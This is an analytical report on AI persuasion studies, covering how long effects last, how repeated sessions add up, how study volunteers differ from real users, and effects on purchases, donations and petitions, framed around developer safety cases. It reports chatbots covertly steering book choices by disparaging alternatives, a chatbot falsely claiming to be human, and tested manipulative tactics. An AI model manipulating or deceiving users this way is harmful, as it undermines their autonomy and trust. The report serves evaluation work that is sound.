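In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36 percent of the immediate effect remained, and in another, 42 percent.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much longer-term follow-up, inviting everyone from their later experiments to answer the same questions again. About 69 percent of the people from the three opinion experiments did so, a median of 10 months after their conversations. AI had originally moved opinion by 12.9 pp, of which 1.9 pp remained (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 14 percent of the AI effect therefore remained, compared with about 5 percent of the human effect. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after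 four and a half months.

The team hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it reused the preregistered statistical models, which left little room to choose a flattering analysis. Sampling error is a bigger problem, because the interval for the share of the effect that survived runs from 3 to 26 percent.

The effect measured right after one persuasive conversation is about seven times the effect on the user's opinion ten months later. If the later opinion is what matters, this gives a safety case a comfortable margin. But a manipulator can choose the timing, and a campaign that talks to voters the night before an election only needs the effect to last until they vote.

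Opinions don't always drift back on this schedule, either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. Each person discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. The changes were still there two weeks later and, according to the paper's abstract, had grown stronger.

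The apparent growth mostly disappears in the larger of the paper's two comparisons. Among the 47 people who came back, ratings of the acts they had judged harshly fell by 0.50 points straight after the conversation and by 0.67 points after two weeks. Ratings of the control acts also fell, by 0.03 and 0.20 points at the same two times, so the difference was 0.47 points both times.

The design also makes the size of this effect uncertain. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings also tend to move toward the middle by chance when people answer a second time. The control acts can't correct for this, because their average rating started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this explanation out with further analyses. Still, a developer can't safely assume that 60 percent of every effect disappears within a month, especially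 for moral judgments.

### Adding up sessions

A little arithmetic shows how much repetition could matter. Suppose each session adds *e* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next session. The total is *e* after one session, *e* + *re* after two, and *e* + *re* + *r*²*e* after three. With more sessions, it approaches

long-run effect = *e* / (1 − *r*)

With one session a month and *r* = 0.4, roughly what the 2025 follow-up found, the long-run effect is 1.7 times that of a single session. The effect reaches 94 percent of this level after three sessions. The best combination of methods in the 2025 study also raised the average effect by a factor of 1.7, so repeating the conversation monthly could increase the effect as much as combining those methods.

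Weekly sessions leave less time for the effect to fade. If 40 percent of it survives four weeks and fading is steady, about 80 percent survives each week, because 0.8 to the fourth power is about 0.4. The long-run effect is then 4.9 times that of a single session when measured just after a session, and 3.9 times just before the next one. It takes about ten weeks to get 90 percent of the way to these levels.

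The result doesn't depend much on which of the two one-month figures is right. Using 36 percent instead of 42 lowers the weekly multiple from 5.1 to 4.4. How often a user comes back matters far more, and a developer can't control that without limiting use.

### Weak points of the formula

The formula assumes that a tenth conversation moves a person as much as the first. For daily sessions, it multiplies the effect by 33, so a model that moves opinion by 13.9 percentage points in one session would move it by about 460 points in total, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

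In a more realistic version, each session closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to full agreement. If average agreement starts at 40 and the first session raises it to 53.9, that session has closed 23 percent of a 60-point gap. If every later session also closes 23 percent of the remaining gap, the total effect can never exceed 60 points.

| Frequency | Share surviving to the next session | Long-run effect if sessions simply add up (pp) | Long-run effect if each session closes 23% of the gap (pp) |
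|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40% | 23 | 20 |
| Weekly | 80% | 68 | 36 |
| Daily | 97% | About 460, which is impossible | 55 |

The ceiling barely changes the figure for monthly sessions but roughly halves it for weekly ones. Even so, 36 pp is 2.6 times the single-session effect. The second version is also only a guess at how opinions change, chosen because it keeps the results within the scale.

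Repeated arguments may also become less persuasive. If a second conversation on the same issue had the same effect as doubling the number of claims in the first, it would add only about 2.6 pp, based on the rough extrapolation from the 2026 claim counts. But a second conversation may work differently, because the user may have forgotten half of the arguments or may come back with an objection that the model can now answer.

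The assumption that persuasion fades at a constant rate fits the data worst. If 40 percent of the effect survived each month, only 0.01 percent would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues measured about 14 percent, and the lower end of their interval is 3 percent. The two follow-ups involved different models and participants, but this is unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference. Opinions seem to fall back quickly at first and then much more slowly.

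The formula *e* / (1 − *r*) can be too low to serve as an upper bound if fading slows over time. Suppose that 1.9 of the 12.9 points never fade, and that the other 11 fade fast enough to leave 40 percent of the total after a month. Twelve monthly sessions would then add up to about 38 points, compared with about 21 from the formula. Each further session would permanently add another 1.9 points, at least until the user reached the end of the scale.

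A developer can avoid guessing the shape of the fading curve. Write *R*(*k*) for the share of an effect that remains after *k* months. If sessions add up, the total after twelve monthly sessions is

total = *e* × (1 + *R*(1) + *R*(2) + … + *R*(11))

Retention presumably doesn't rise with time, so *R*(1) to *R*(9) are at most 0.4, and *R*(10) and *R*(11) are at most about 0.15. The total is at most 1 + 9 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.15 = 4.9 times the single-session effect. This is much higher than 1.7 because we don't know what happens between the first month and the tenth. If another follow-up found that 25 percent of the effect remained after three months, the limit would drop to 3.9.

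This calculation still relies on later sessions adding no more than the first did. A user who has come to trust the model might be easier to persuade, so the true total could be higher. Hackenburg and colleagues call for future work to test whether repeated conversation sustains or compounds the effect. Their own participants had about four conversations each in the opinion experiments, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different issue, so the results don't show the effect of repeated conversations about the same issue.

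### Experiments that lasted weeks

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to repeated persuasion. In it, 770 Italian adults talked to an AI model once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and the same topic, which was climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their initial arguments.

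The paper presents the dataset but doesn't report whether opinions moved less in the fourth week than in the first, though others can check because the data are public. The data would be a weak basis for an upper bound, because the researchers told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments rather than to persuade them of anything. The paper also describes no control group, and people's own estimates of how far a chat changed their minds are different from ratings taken before and after it. Dropout is another concern, since only 29 percent of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset, and they may be the ones who got on best with the AI.

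Some evidence suggests that people don't grow resistant. In the month-long study of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI during conversations rose from 20.9 percent at the start to 28.5 percent in week 4, with no significant change after week 2. The AI also agreed with participants more often as the weeks went on. These results make it harder to assume that repeated arguments stop working, but they don't give a value for *e* in later sessions, because agreeing with a chatbot during a conversation is a weaker outcome than a changed opinion.

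*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that comes closer to showing what one session misses. The researchers modified a Llama model by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. Higher settings made the model act warm, talk about itself and try to form a relationship, while lower settings made it cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different settings and had them talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

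After a month of regular use, people who had talked to the warm versions believed more strongly that AI is really conscious than people who had talked to the cold versions, by 4.93 percentage points. When people had only one conversation and were asked a month later, the difference was 0.88 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Nobody had told the model to argue that AI is conscious, although the warm versions expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. The belief seems to have shifted as a side effect of the model's manner.

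This counts against the idea that persuasion experiments exaggerate influence because ordinary chatbots don't argue for a side. A developer that tested only one session, or measured only the opinions the model was trying to change, could have missed the shift.

These numbers are a weak test of the formula. If the effects of sessions simply added up, twenty sessions should leave at least twenty times the effect that one session leaves after a month, since nearly all of the twenty would be more recent. The estimates differ by a factor of less than six, but the single-session estimate is too imprecise for this to count against adding up, because a true value of 0.2 pp would fit a factor of twenty quite well. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

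### Memory and attachment

Familiarity could raise a model's influence even if its arguments stayed the same. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the persuaders and participants in their experiments were strangers, whereas messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They give this as a reason AI might not be more persuasive than a trusted friend or doctor. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year could be more persuasive than one they have just started using.

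In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to the model while enjoying it less. At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also felt less understood over time. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and rose faster with the warm ones. A developer that used enjoyment as a proxy for influence would conclude that the novelty was wearing off, although other signs pointed to a growing bond.

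Reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, was the measure most relevant to persuasion. It was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. The topic mattered more. People who discussed emotional and personal matters relied on the model 8.6 points more than people who discussed UK politics, and this gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A persuasion experiment about policy may therefore use the kind of conversation in which people rely on the model least.

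Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, about halfway between the unmodified Llama model (0) and the warmest version (1). The warmest version put some people off. A developer that turned the warmth up as far as possible to measure the worst case would therefore get a lower estimate than with a moderate setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of 0.28, so companies' models are already fairly close to the most effective setting.

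Memory had limited effects. The researchers let some versions of the model see the participant's earlier conversations, but not others. Participants noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with the history and 33 without it. Memory didn't make the model measurably more engaging or likeable, though it made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious and led people to see the model as slightly more of a friend than a tool. These limited effects fit the small gain from personal data in the 2025 experiments, but neither team tested a model that remembers months of conversations and is instructed to use them to persuade.

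In a similar trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot were more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after adjusting for how dependent they had been earlier.

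It isn't clear that the extra time caused the dependence. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming dependent will probably talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how a month of use compares with none. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, though one person averaged 28. That range is relevant to a safety case because a single session is least informative about the users who have the most conversations.

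The two trials' results differ somewhat on which conversations create a bond. Holding time spent constant, Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people assigned personal topics than among those who chose their own. Kirk's team found more reliance with emotional topics, but compared them with political ones and measured something different. Neither trial tested whether dependent users are easier to persuade. The trials support adding margin for familiarity but don't show how many points to add.

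### Measuring accumulation directly

A developer could test the formula with a month-long version of the standard persuasion experiment. One group would have four weekly persuasive conversations about the same issue. A second would have three neutral conversations and then a persuasive one, and a third would have only neutral ones. Everyone would rate their view of the issue at the start and after the last session. The accumulation factor for four weeks is the first group's effect divided by the second group's.

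The possible results are far enough apart to distinguish. For a model that moves opinion by 13.9 pp in one session, the simple sum predicts about 41 pp after four weekly sessions, and the version in which each session closes part of the gap predicts 31 pp. If later sessions only restore what has faded, the effect should stay near 14 pp. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 16 points, the first group's effect would have a 95 percent interval of about ±2 points. The interval would be somewhat wider in practice, because a rating from a month earlier predicts the final rating less well than one from a few minutes earlier.

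At the pay and conversation length of the 2026 experiments, 6,000 conversations would cost about £17,000. Keeping people in the study is harder, because those who find the model annoying are likely to leave, and those who stay may be easier to persuade. Kirk and colleagues nonetheless kept 89 percent of their participants for the full month, with a session every weekday. The developer would also have to contact participants again several months later, since four weeks is too short to show whether a small part of each session's effect is permanent.

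## Survey participants and ordinary users

Even in a single conversation, survey participants may not react the way ordinary users do. They volunteered, earned money for staying, and knew that researchers would look at their answers. Some of these conditions make people easier to persuade than in everyday life, but others may make them harder.

### Attention

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4 to assess how engaged participants were and excluded those who weren't paying attention. If a tenth of the sample had ignored the model completely, an effect of 13.9 pp among the rest would have averaged about 12.5 pp across the whole sample. The team acknowledges that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

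A campaign also has to get people to start the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Most experiments measure only the second step. In the paper's first experiment, talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for a policy on immigrants' college tuition by about 13 percentage points. If a campaign invited people to have that conversation and 2 percent agreed, the average effect across everyone invited would be about 0.26 points, a fiftieth of the measured effect.

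However, the 20,000 people who accept might move by more than 13 percentage points. They chose to talk, perhaps because they hadn't made up their minds. People who ask a chatbot about their own lives may also pay closer attention than any survey participant. For example, someone deciding whether to sell a house will probably read the reply more carefully than someone paid £12 an hour to discuss a policy. Paying participants makes the measured effect too high only for users who would skim the replies or leave the conversation.

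### Opposing voices

Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that, outside an experiment, people whom a model persuades in one direction will probably also encounter persuasion in the other, especially during an election. He also expects whatever caused a person's original belief to regain its influence. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues partly support him, because a second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the effect of the first.

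But those participants heard the correction because the researchers arranged it. A user who asks a chatbot for investment tips and tells nobody may never hear the other side. Even in politics, one side may have better tools. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Experiments without opposing messages therefore overstate the effect on a voter in a busy campaign, but perhaps not on someone making a private decision.

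### Pleasing the researcher

Participants may say they agree because they think the researchers want them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Comparing them with a control group that chatted about a neutral subject doesn't remove this effect, because people in that group get no hint about which answer the researchers want.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness or careless answers can't easily explain effects that last for months. The lasting effects are good evidence that some of the persuasion was real, but weaker evidence of how much. Only about a seventh of the effect remained in their long-term follow-up, so politeness could in principle account for most of the immediate effect. In the 2025 study, roughly 40 percent remained after one month, so politeness can explain at most about 60 percent of the immediate effect, assuming that people had stopped trying to please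 by then. Ordinary fading probably explains much of the loss.

A demand effect errs in the safe direction for an upper bound by raising it, but nobody knows the size of the effect, so a developer can't rely on it to offset errors that make the bound too low.

### Consent and warnings

Consent may instead lower the measured effect, because people who expect persuasion can prepare to resist it. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

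Ordinary users often get no such warning. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that a dish is Kamala Harris' favorite. One remark like that surely moves people less than several minutes of argument, but the user has no reason to be on guard. Because Lin and colleagues warned everyone, their results can't show how much the warning reduced the effect.

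*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the researchers also debriefed everyone afterward and randomized which side the chatbot took, so that the study wouldn't shift opinion overall. A debriefing comes too late to change the immediate effect, but it could reduce what remains a month later if it leads people to distrust what the chatbot told them. A scammer's victims get no debriefing, so the effect may fade more slowly in a real case of deception than it does in studies.

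### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

Unlike people who open ChatGPT, participants in the 2026 experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a machine or a person, and this difference may matter.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

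Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many thought it couldn't hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Someone who doesn't argue back also doesn't come up with reasons to keep their original view.

Chen and colleagues found no such difference in their first experiment, in which the chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 95 percent interval is about ±1.6 percentage points, compared with a total effect of about 9.

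The two results may be compatible. Most people have weak views about when to exercise, so a bit less arguing could make a large difference, whereas views on immigration are harder to shift. Or Chen's participants may not have believed a chatbot that claimed to be human. About 75 percent of people in an earlier debate experiment correctly guessed that they were facing GPT-4, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. Those who thought they were facing an AI also shifted more. However, people's beliefs about their partner weren't randomly assigned, and some may have guessed "AI" because the arguments impressed them.

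The resulting error in an upper bound is probably small. If a quarter of participants mistake the AI for a person, and knowing the truth would move them 4 pp further, the measured effect is 1 pp lower than it would be among users who all know. At the top of Chen's interval, the error is 0.4 pp. A developer can avoid this error by telling participants that they are talking to an AI, as Lin's team and the 2025 British study did.

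For covert use, the developer would need the opposite test, because a campaign or scammer can have the model pose as a person. Chen's result suggests that doing so adds little to the persuasiveness of the model's policy arguments. Posing as someone the user knows may matter much more.

### The same method in three countries

The election experiments give the clearest evidence that a result from one population can greatly understate the effect in another. Science News reports that the American participants talked to a chatbot for about six minutes in late summer 2024. Among those who favored Trump, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved opinion 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The reverse effect was smaller, at 1.5 points according to Waldron and more than two according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

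Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, and chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP in a report published by Vanguard that roughly one in 25 US respondents switched their stated voting intention, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland. He added that intentions aren't the same as actual votes.

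A developer that had tested only Americans and added a 50% safety margin would have claimed an upper bound of 5.9 points, well below the effect in the other two countries.

Nationality may not be the cause. By 2024, Americans had heard about Trump for years, and a chatbot can do little to change minds that are already made up. Science News similarly concludes that chatbots could tip elections in which voters are still undecided. If so, the 3.9 points might be too low even for Americans choosing between two unknown candidates for a local office. The experiments also differed in candidates and year, so three elections aren't enough to separate these explanations.

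Persuasion effects also depend on the subject. In the 2025 British study, the most persuasive combination of methods moved initial opponents by 26.1 pp, nearly seven times the American figure. Those conversations were about policies rather than presidential candidates, and the researchers had chosen the combination for its strength. For an upper bound, a developer should test people with weak opinions on a subject they haven't thought about much, so a famous election is close to the worst choice.

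### People who aren't in the experiments

Every participant in these studies chose to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. They might be more stubborn, or less used to weighing arguments and easier to sway. The team's checks on first-time participants and subgroups don't show how such people would respond, since they cover only volunteers.

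Researchers have some evidence about how experience with AI affects susceptibility to persuasion. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington told Science News that people who know more about how AI models work seem to be less susceptible to their persuasion. Regulars on survey websites are probably more familiar with chatbots than the general public, and many participants in the 2026 experiments came back for several sessions. If both points hold, the measured effect is lower than the effect on people who have barely used AI. The gap should shrink as more people get used to chatbots.

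Researchers also have to treat participants decently. Lin's chatbots had instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based. Chen and colleagues allowed more. One version of their chatbot falsely claimed to be human, and all versions tried to build rapport by showing vulnerability. But no ethics committee is likely to let a chatbot threaten people, impersonate a relative in trouble, or demand their savings within the hour. When Google DeepMind told its model to use manipulative tactics, the tactics added little to the effect of giving it a hidden goal. This is mildly reassuring about appeals to fear or guilt in a study where participants had little to lose, but it doesn't extend to real threats.

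People in distress are the hardest group to account for. Someone in the middle of a breakdown probably won't sign up to discuss UK policy, and the few who did would barely affect the average. A developer would have to study them separately. About 500 people in each of two groups would be enough statistically, but the experiment would mean deliberately trying to influence people who are poorly able to resist.

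A safer study could have the model argue for something that is good for participants, such as seeing a doctor. The effect of harmful advice would still be uncertain, because a distressed person may welcome good advice and distrust harmful advice, or the reverse. Results from healthy volunteers don't resolve this uncertainty either. A developer therefore has no good reason to assume that the measured effect overstates the real effect on distressed or dependent users.

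### The case that experiments exaggerate

Many researchers think AI will be much less persuasive in practice than the measured effects suggest. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon accepts that models can persuade people but calls this the "easy" part. He says that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's persuasive power for the foreseeable future.

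Research on political advertising supports the same conclusion. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) drew on 59 randomized experiments and found that ads had small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. Waldron reports that the chatbots' effect on Trump voters was roughly four times that of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. That implies an effect of about 1 point for the ads, so the chatbots' effect was still fairly small.

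Chen and colleagues compared chatbots and ads directly in their second experiment, in which 5,267 people talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watched a 30- to 60-second campaign ad, or saw something unrelated. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The ads were slightly more persuasive than the chatbot, by 0.059 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.018), or about 1.5 percentage points.

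The chatbot may have done poorly because Chen and colleagues based its instructions on the training of human canvassers, with plenty of listening and compassion. The 2025 study later found that a similar strategy worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Chen's chatbot also wrote only 281 words in a typical conversation, fewer than AI averaged per message in the 2026 experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a model could do with a better prompt.

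Chen and colleagues' argument about reaching voters doesn't depend on the prompt. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to engage, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they thought traditional methods were much easier to scale up. They concluded that chatbots probably didn't pose a substantial threat to democratic societies in 2025, and that the risk would grow as more people used them.

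The attention bottleneck applies mainly to outsiders who have to draw people into a conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbot had 121 million daily users in March 2025. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A model that itself favors one side would already reach these users. A developer can therefore cite the bottleneck when arguing about political campaigns, but not about its own product's influence on regular users.

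### Why the effect might not be visible yet

AI could be very persuasive without anyone having noticed by now. Suppose 1 percent of an electorate has one persuasive conversation each, and each conversation raises that person's chance of voting for the favored candidate by 3 pp. The candidate gains 0.03 pp overall, which no opinion poll could detect, even though the effect per conversation is large by the standards of political campaigning. A failure to notice any effect would be strong evidence against AI's persuasiveness if AI persuasion were widespread and easy to measure.

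A randomized field trial can do better, but it has to be enormous if few people respond. Say a campaign has an AI text a random half of its contact list, and 5 percent of those people get into a real conversation. With an effect of 3 pp per conversation, the average difference between the halves is 0.15 pp. If the race is close, the number of people needed in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting this is about

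*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.0015² ≈ 1.7 million

A smaller trial would probably find no effect even if the conversations worked. The campaign could reduce the number of people needed to about 4,400 per group by randomly assigning people to a persuasive or neutral conversation only after they reply. That trial would measure the effect on people who reply, which is what persuasion experiments are designed to estimate. Because the ballot is secret, the campaign would also have to ask people how they voted, and many wouldn't answer.

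Such trials are becoming more practical. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that human volunteers already hold two-way text conversations with voters that measurably affect voter behavior. Campaigns now reportedly use AI for such conversations as well. One of the team's sources is a 2026 case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, self-published by the company Convos. An independent randomized trial would be much stronger evidence, especially if the researchers published the reply rate along with the effect.

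The lack of a visible effect on elections so far is weak evidence about how persuasive a conversation with a model is. It is better evidence that few people have had such conversations, or that the effects of the two sides' persuasion have largely cancelled out. Either could change while a model is still in use.

### Where the measured effect is likely to be too high

The net direction depends on who the users are, so a safety case has to name them.

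| Users | How they differ from participants | Likely error in the measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone a campaign contacts | Most never start a conversation | Too high, often by a large factor |
| Users discussing a familiar political subject | They hear other views and may lose interest | Probably too high |
| Voters with weaker opinions than the participants | They have less to hold on to | Too low |
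| People asking for advice on a private decision | They pay close attention, expect no persuasion and may ask nobody else | Unknown |
| Distressed or dependent users | Studies rarely include them and can't put them under real pressure | Unknown, plausibly too low |

The second row is a judgment rather than a measurement, because nobody has tested the same model with the same arguments on both paid participants and ordinary users. A developer is better placed to do this than outside researchers because it can invite its own users. It could ask a random sample of them to take part in a persuasion experiment inside the product, then compare the result with one from a survey website. The users would still have to consent, but they would be people who already rely on the model. If the measured effect were higher among them, the developer would know that its survey result was too low as an upper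 bound.

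## Opinions, purchases, donations and other outcomes

Most effects measured so far are shifts on an opinion scale, but the harms that worry developers are usually actions, such as voting, paying or refusing a treatment. Researchers have begun to measure actions too, and the results differ from those for opinions in size and in which prompts work best, so an upper bound on one outcome doesn't carry over to another.

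### Choosing a sponsored book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks each chose one from a catalog of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. Software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The experiment had five conditions:

| Condition | How people met the sponsored books | Share choosing one |
|---|---|---|
| Search–Placement | A search engine listed them first | 22.4% |
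| Chat–Placement | A chatbot displayed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chat–Persuasion | The chatbot had instructions to steer people toward them | 61.2% |
| Chat–Persuasion, Explicit | The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chat–Persuasion, Subtle | The same, with instructions to hide the intent | 40.7% |

Someone picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The gap of 34.4 percentage points between Chat–Persuasion and Chat–Placement is the best estimate of what persuasion added, because both used the same interface.

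The 34.4 pp effect on book choices is a difference in the share of people who made a certain choice, while the 13.9 pp shift in political opinion is an average distance on a scale. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that AI is more than twice as good at selling books as at changing minds. Suppose a reader would rate five books at 72, 71, 70, 70 and 69 out of 100. A chatbot that raises the last rating by 4 points changes which book the reader chooses. If the ratings were 90, 40, 40, 40 and 40, the same increase would not change the choice. The share of people who switch therefore depends on how close the options' ratings are, and a chatbot that looks up five books matching the same request will often find close ones.

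The size of the effect also depends on which decision the researchers count. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, so the chatbot changed which book people picked without making them want a book more. If 35 percent kept their book in every condition, whether or not it was sponsored, the share of participants keeping a sponsored book would rise from about 9 percent to 21 percent. On that assumption, the experiment shows an effect of 34 pp on choices, about 12 pp on sponsored sales and no significant effect on total sales.

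The researchers argue that people endorsed the choices AI had steered them into, since they kept their books as often as anyone else. Indifference would explain this just as well. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the cash, so most participants valued their book at less than $2 and may have been just as happy with another decent novel.

The tactics that predicted success differed from those that work for opinions. The strongest predictor of a reader choosing a sponsored book was how much the model added caveats and warnings about the other books, followed by how flatly it described them. Tailoring the pitch to the reader also predicted success, whereas personal data added only 0.43 pp in the 2025 opinion experiments. These are correlations, because the experiment didn't control when the models used each tactic. Still, a developer who had only tuned a prompt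 for arguing about policy would have had no reason to try disparaging the alternatives.

### Giving away a bonus

In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,888 people talk to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a chatbot about a neutral subject. Each participant could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

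People who talked to the persuasive AI gave 21.3 pp more of their £1 bonus than the control group did (95 percent interval 16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pp (1.5 to 11.6). AI was therefore about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money, but only roughly twice as effective as canvassers from the same firm at changing opinions on policy. A developer that relied on the policy comparison would have underestimated AI's lead at raising money.

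The share of people who donated was 6.0 pp higher with AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave 12.9 pp more of their bonus. An upper bound on the average donation is therefore not an upper bound on how much a typical donor gives.

About four and a half months later, the team gave participants another £1 and asked them again to donate. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new donation, and the difference between them was 1.4 pp (−2.2 to 5.0). For opinions, this kind of fading gives a safety case some margin. It helps much less with payments, because the charity keeps the money from the first conversation, as a scammer would.

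### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether effects on opinions predict effects on actions. AI models talked to 14,779 UK adults for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 pp in the first experiment and 19.7 pp in the second.

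The conditions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

These experiments have too few conditions to establish that the true correlation is zero. A rough calculation gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first figure and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, and sampling error in each condition's effect also pulls the measured correlation toward zero. The two effects could be moderately related. But the experiments provide no evidence that they are closely related, which a developer would need in order to infer one from the other.

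The information prompt, which was the most effective at changing opinions, raised signing by 16.2 pp, the least of the eight strategies. A prompt that described every strategy and let the model choose raised it by 23.7 pp. How much people felt they had learned was closely related to a strategy's effect on opinions (a correlation of 0.85) but not to its effect on signing (−0.16).

Chance accounts for some of the ranking. With about 1,000 people per strategy, sampling error alone would spread eight equally good strategies over roughly 4 pp, and the team observed a spread of 7.5 pp. In the first experiment, the information prompt did about as well on signing as the other prompts (12 pp versus 13 pp). The evidence that dense information has no special advantage in getting people to act is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hinders them.

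The likely reason is that opinions and signing are affected mostly in different people. The effects on opinions were concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, and the effects on signing among those who did. Supporters have little room to change their opinions but may not yet have acted on them. This complicates the choice of participants. People with weak views are a good worst case for a shift in opinion, but the people most easily moved to political action may already agree.

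Measured effects can differ widely even for the same kind of action. Participants in the first petition experiment could also donate part of a bonus to the organization behind the petition. The conversations raised these donations by 4.9 pp of the bonus, less than a quarter of the effect in the Save the Children experiment. The models in the petition experiment were instructed to get a signature rather than a donation, and the charities, models and bonuses also differed between the experiments. A developer that used 4.9 pp as its upper bound on donations would have underestimated the Save the Children effect by a factor of more than four.

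### Repeating elicitation for each outcome

A developer can't find the best prompt for changing opinions and then use it to measure effects on every other outcome. A developer who had done this with petitions would have used the information prompt and measured an effect of 16.2 pp. Adding about 3 pp for sampling error gives a limit of around 19 pp, but the combined prompt's effect exceeds that by more than 4 pp. Anyone could write such a prompt, so the bound would fail without any fine-tuning or special data.

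Other elicitation methods have the same problem. A reward model trained on changes of opinion would probably pick replies that people learn a lot from, and learning had no clear relationship with signing. The developer would have to collect conversations that ended in a signature, a purchase or a payment, and train a separate reward model for each outcome.

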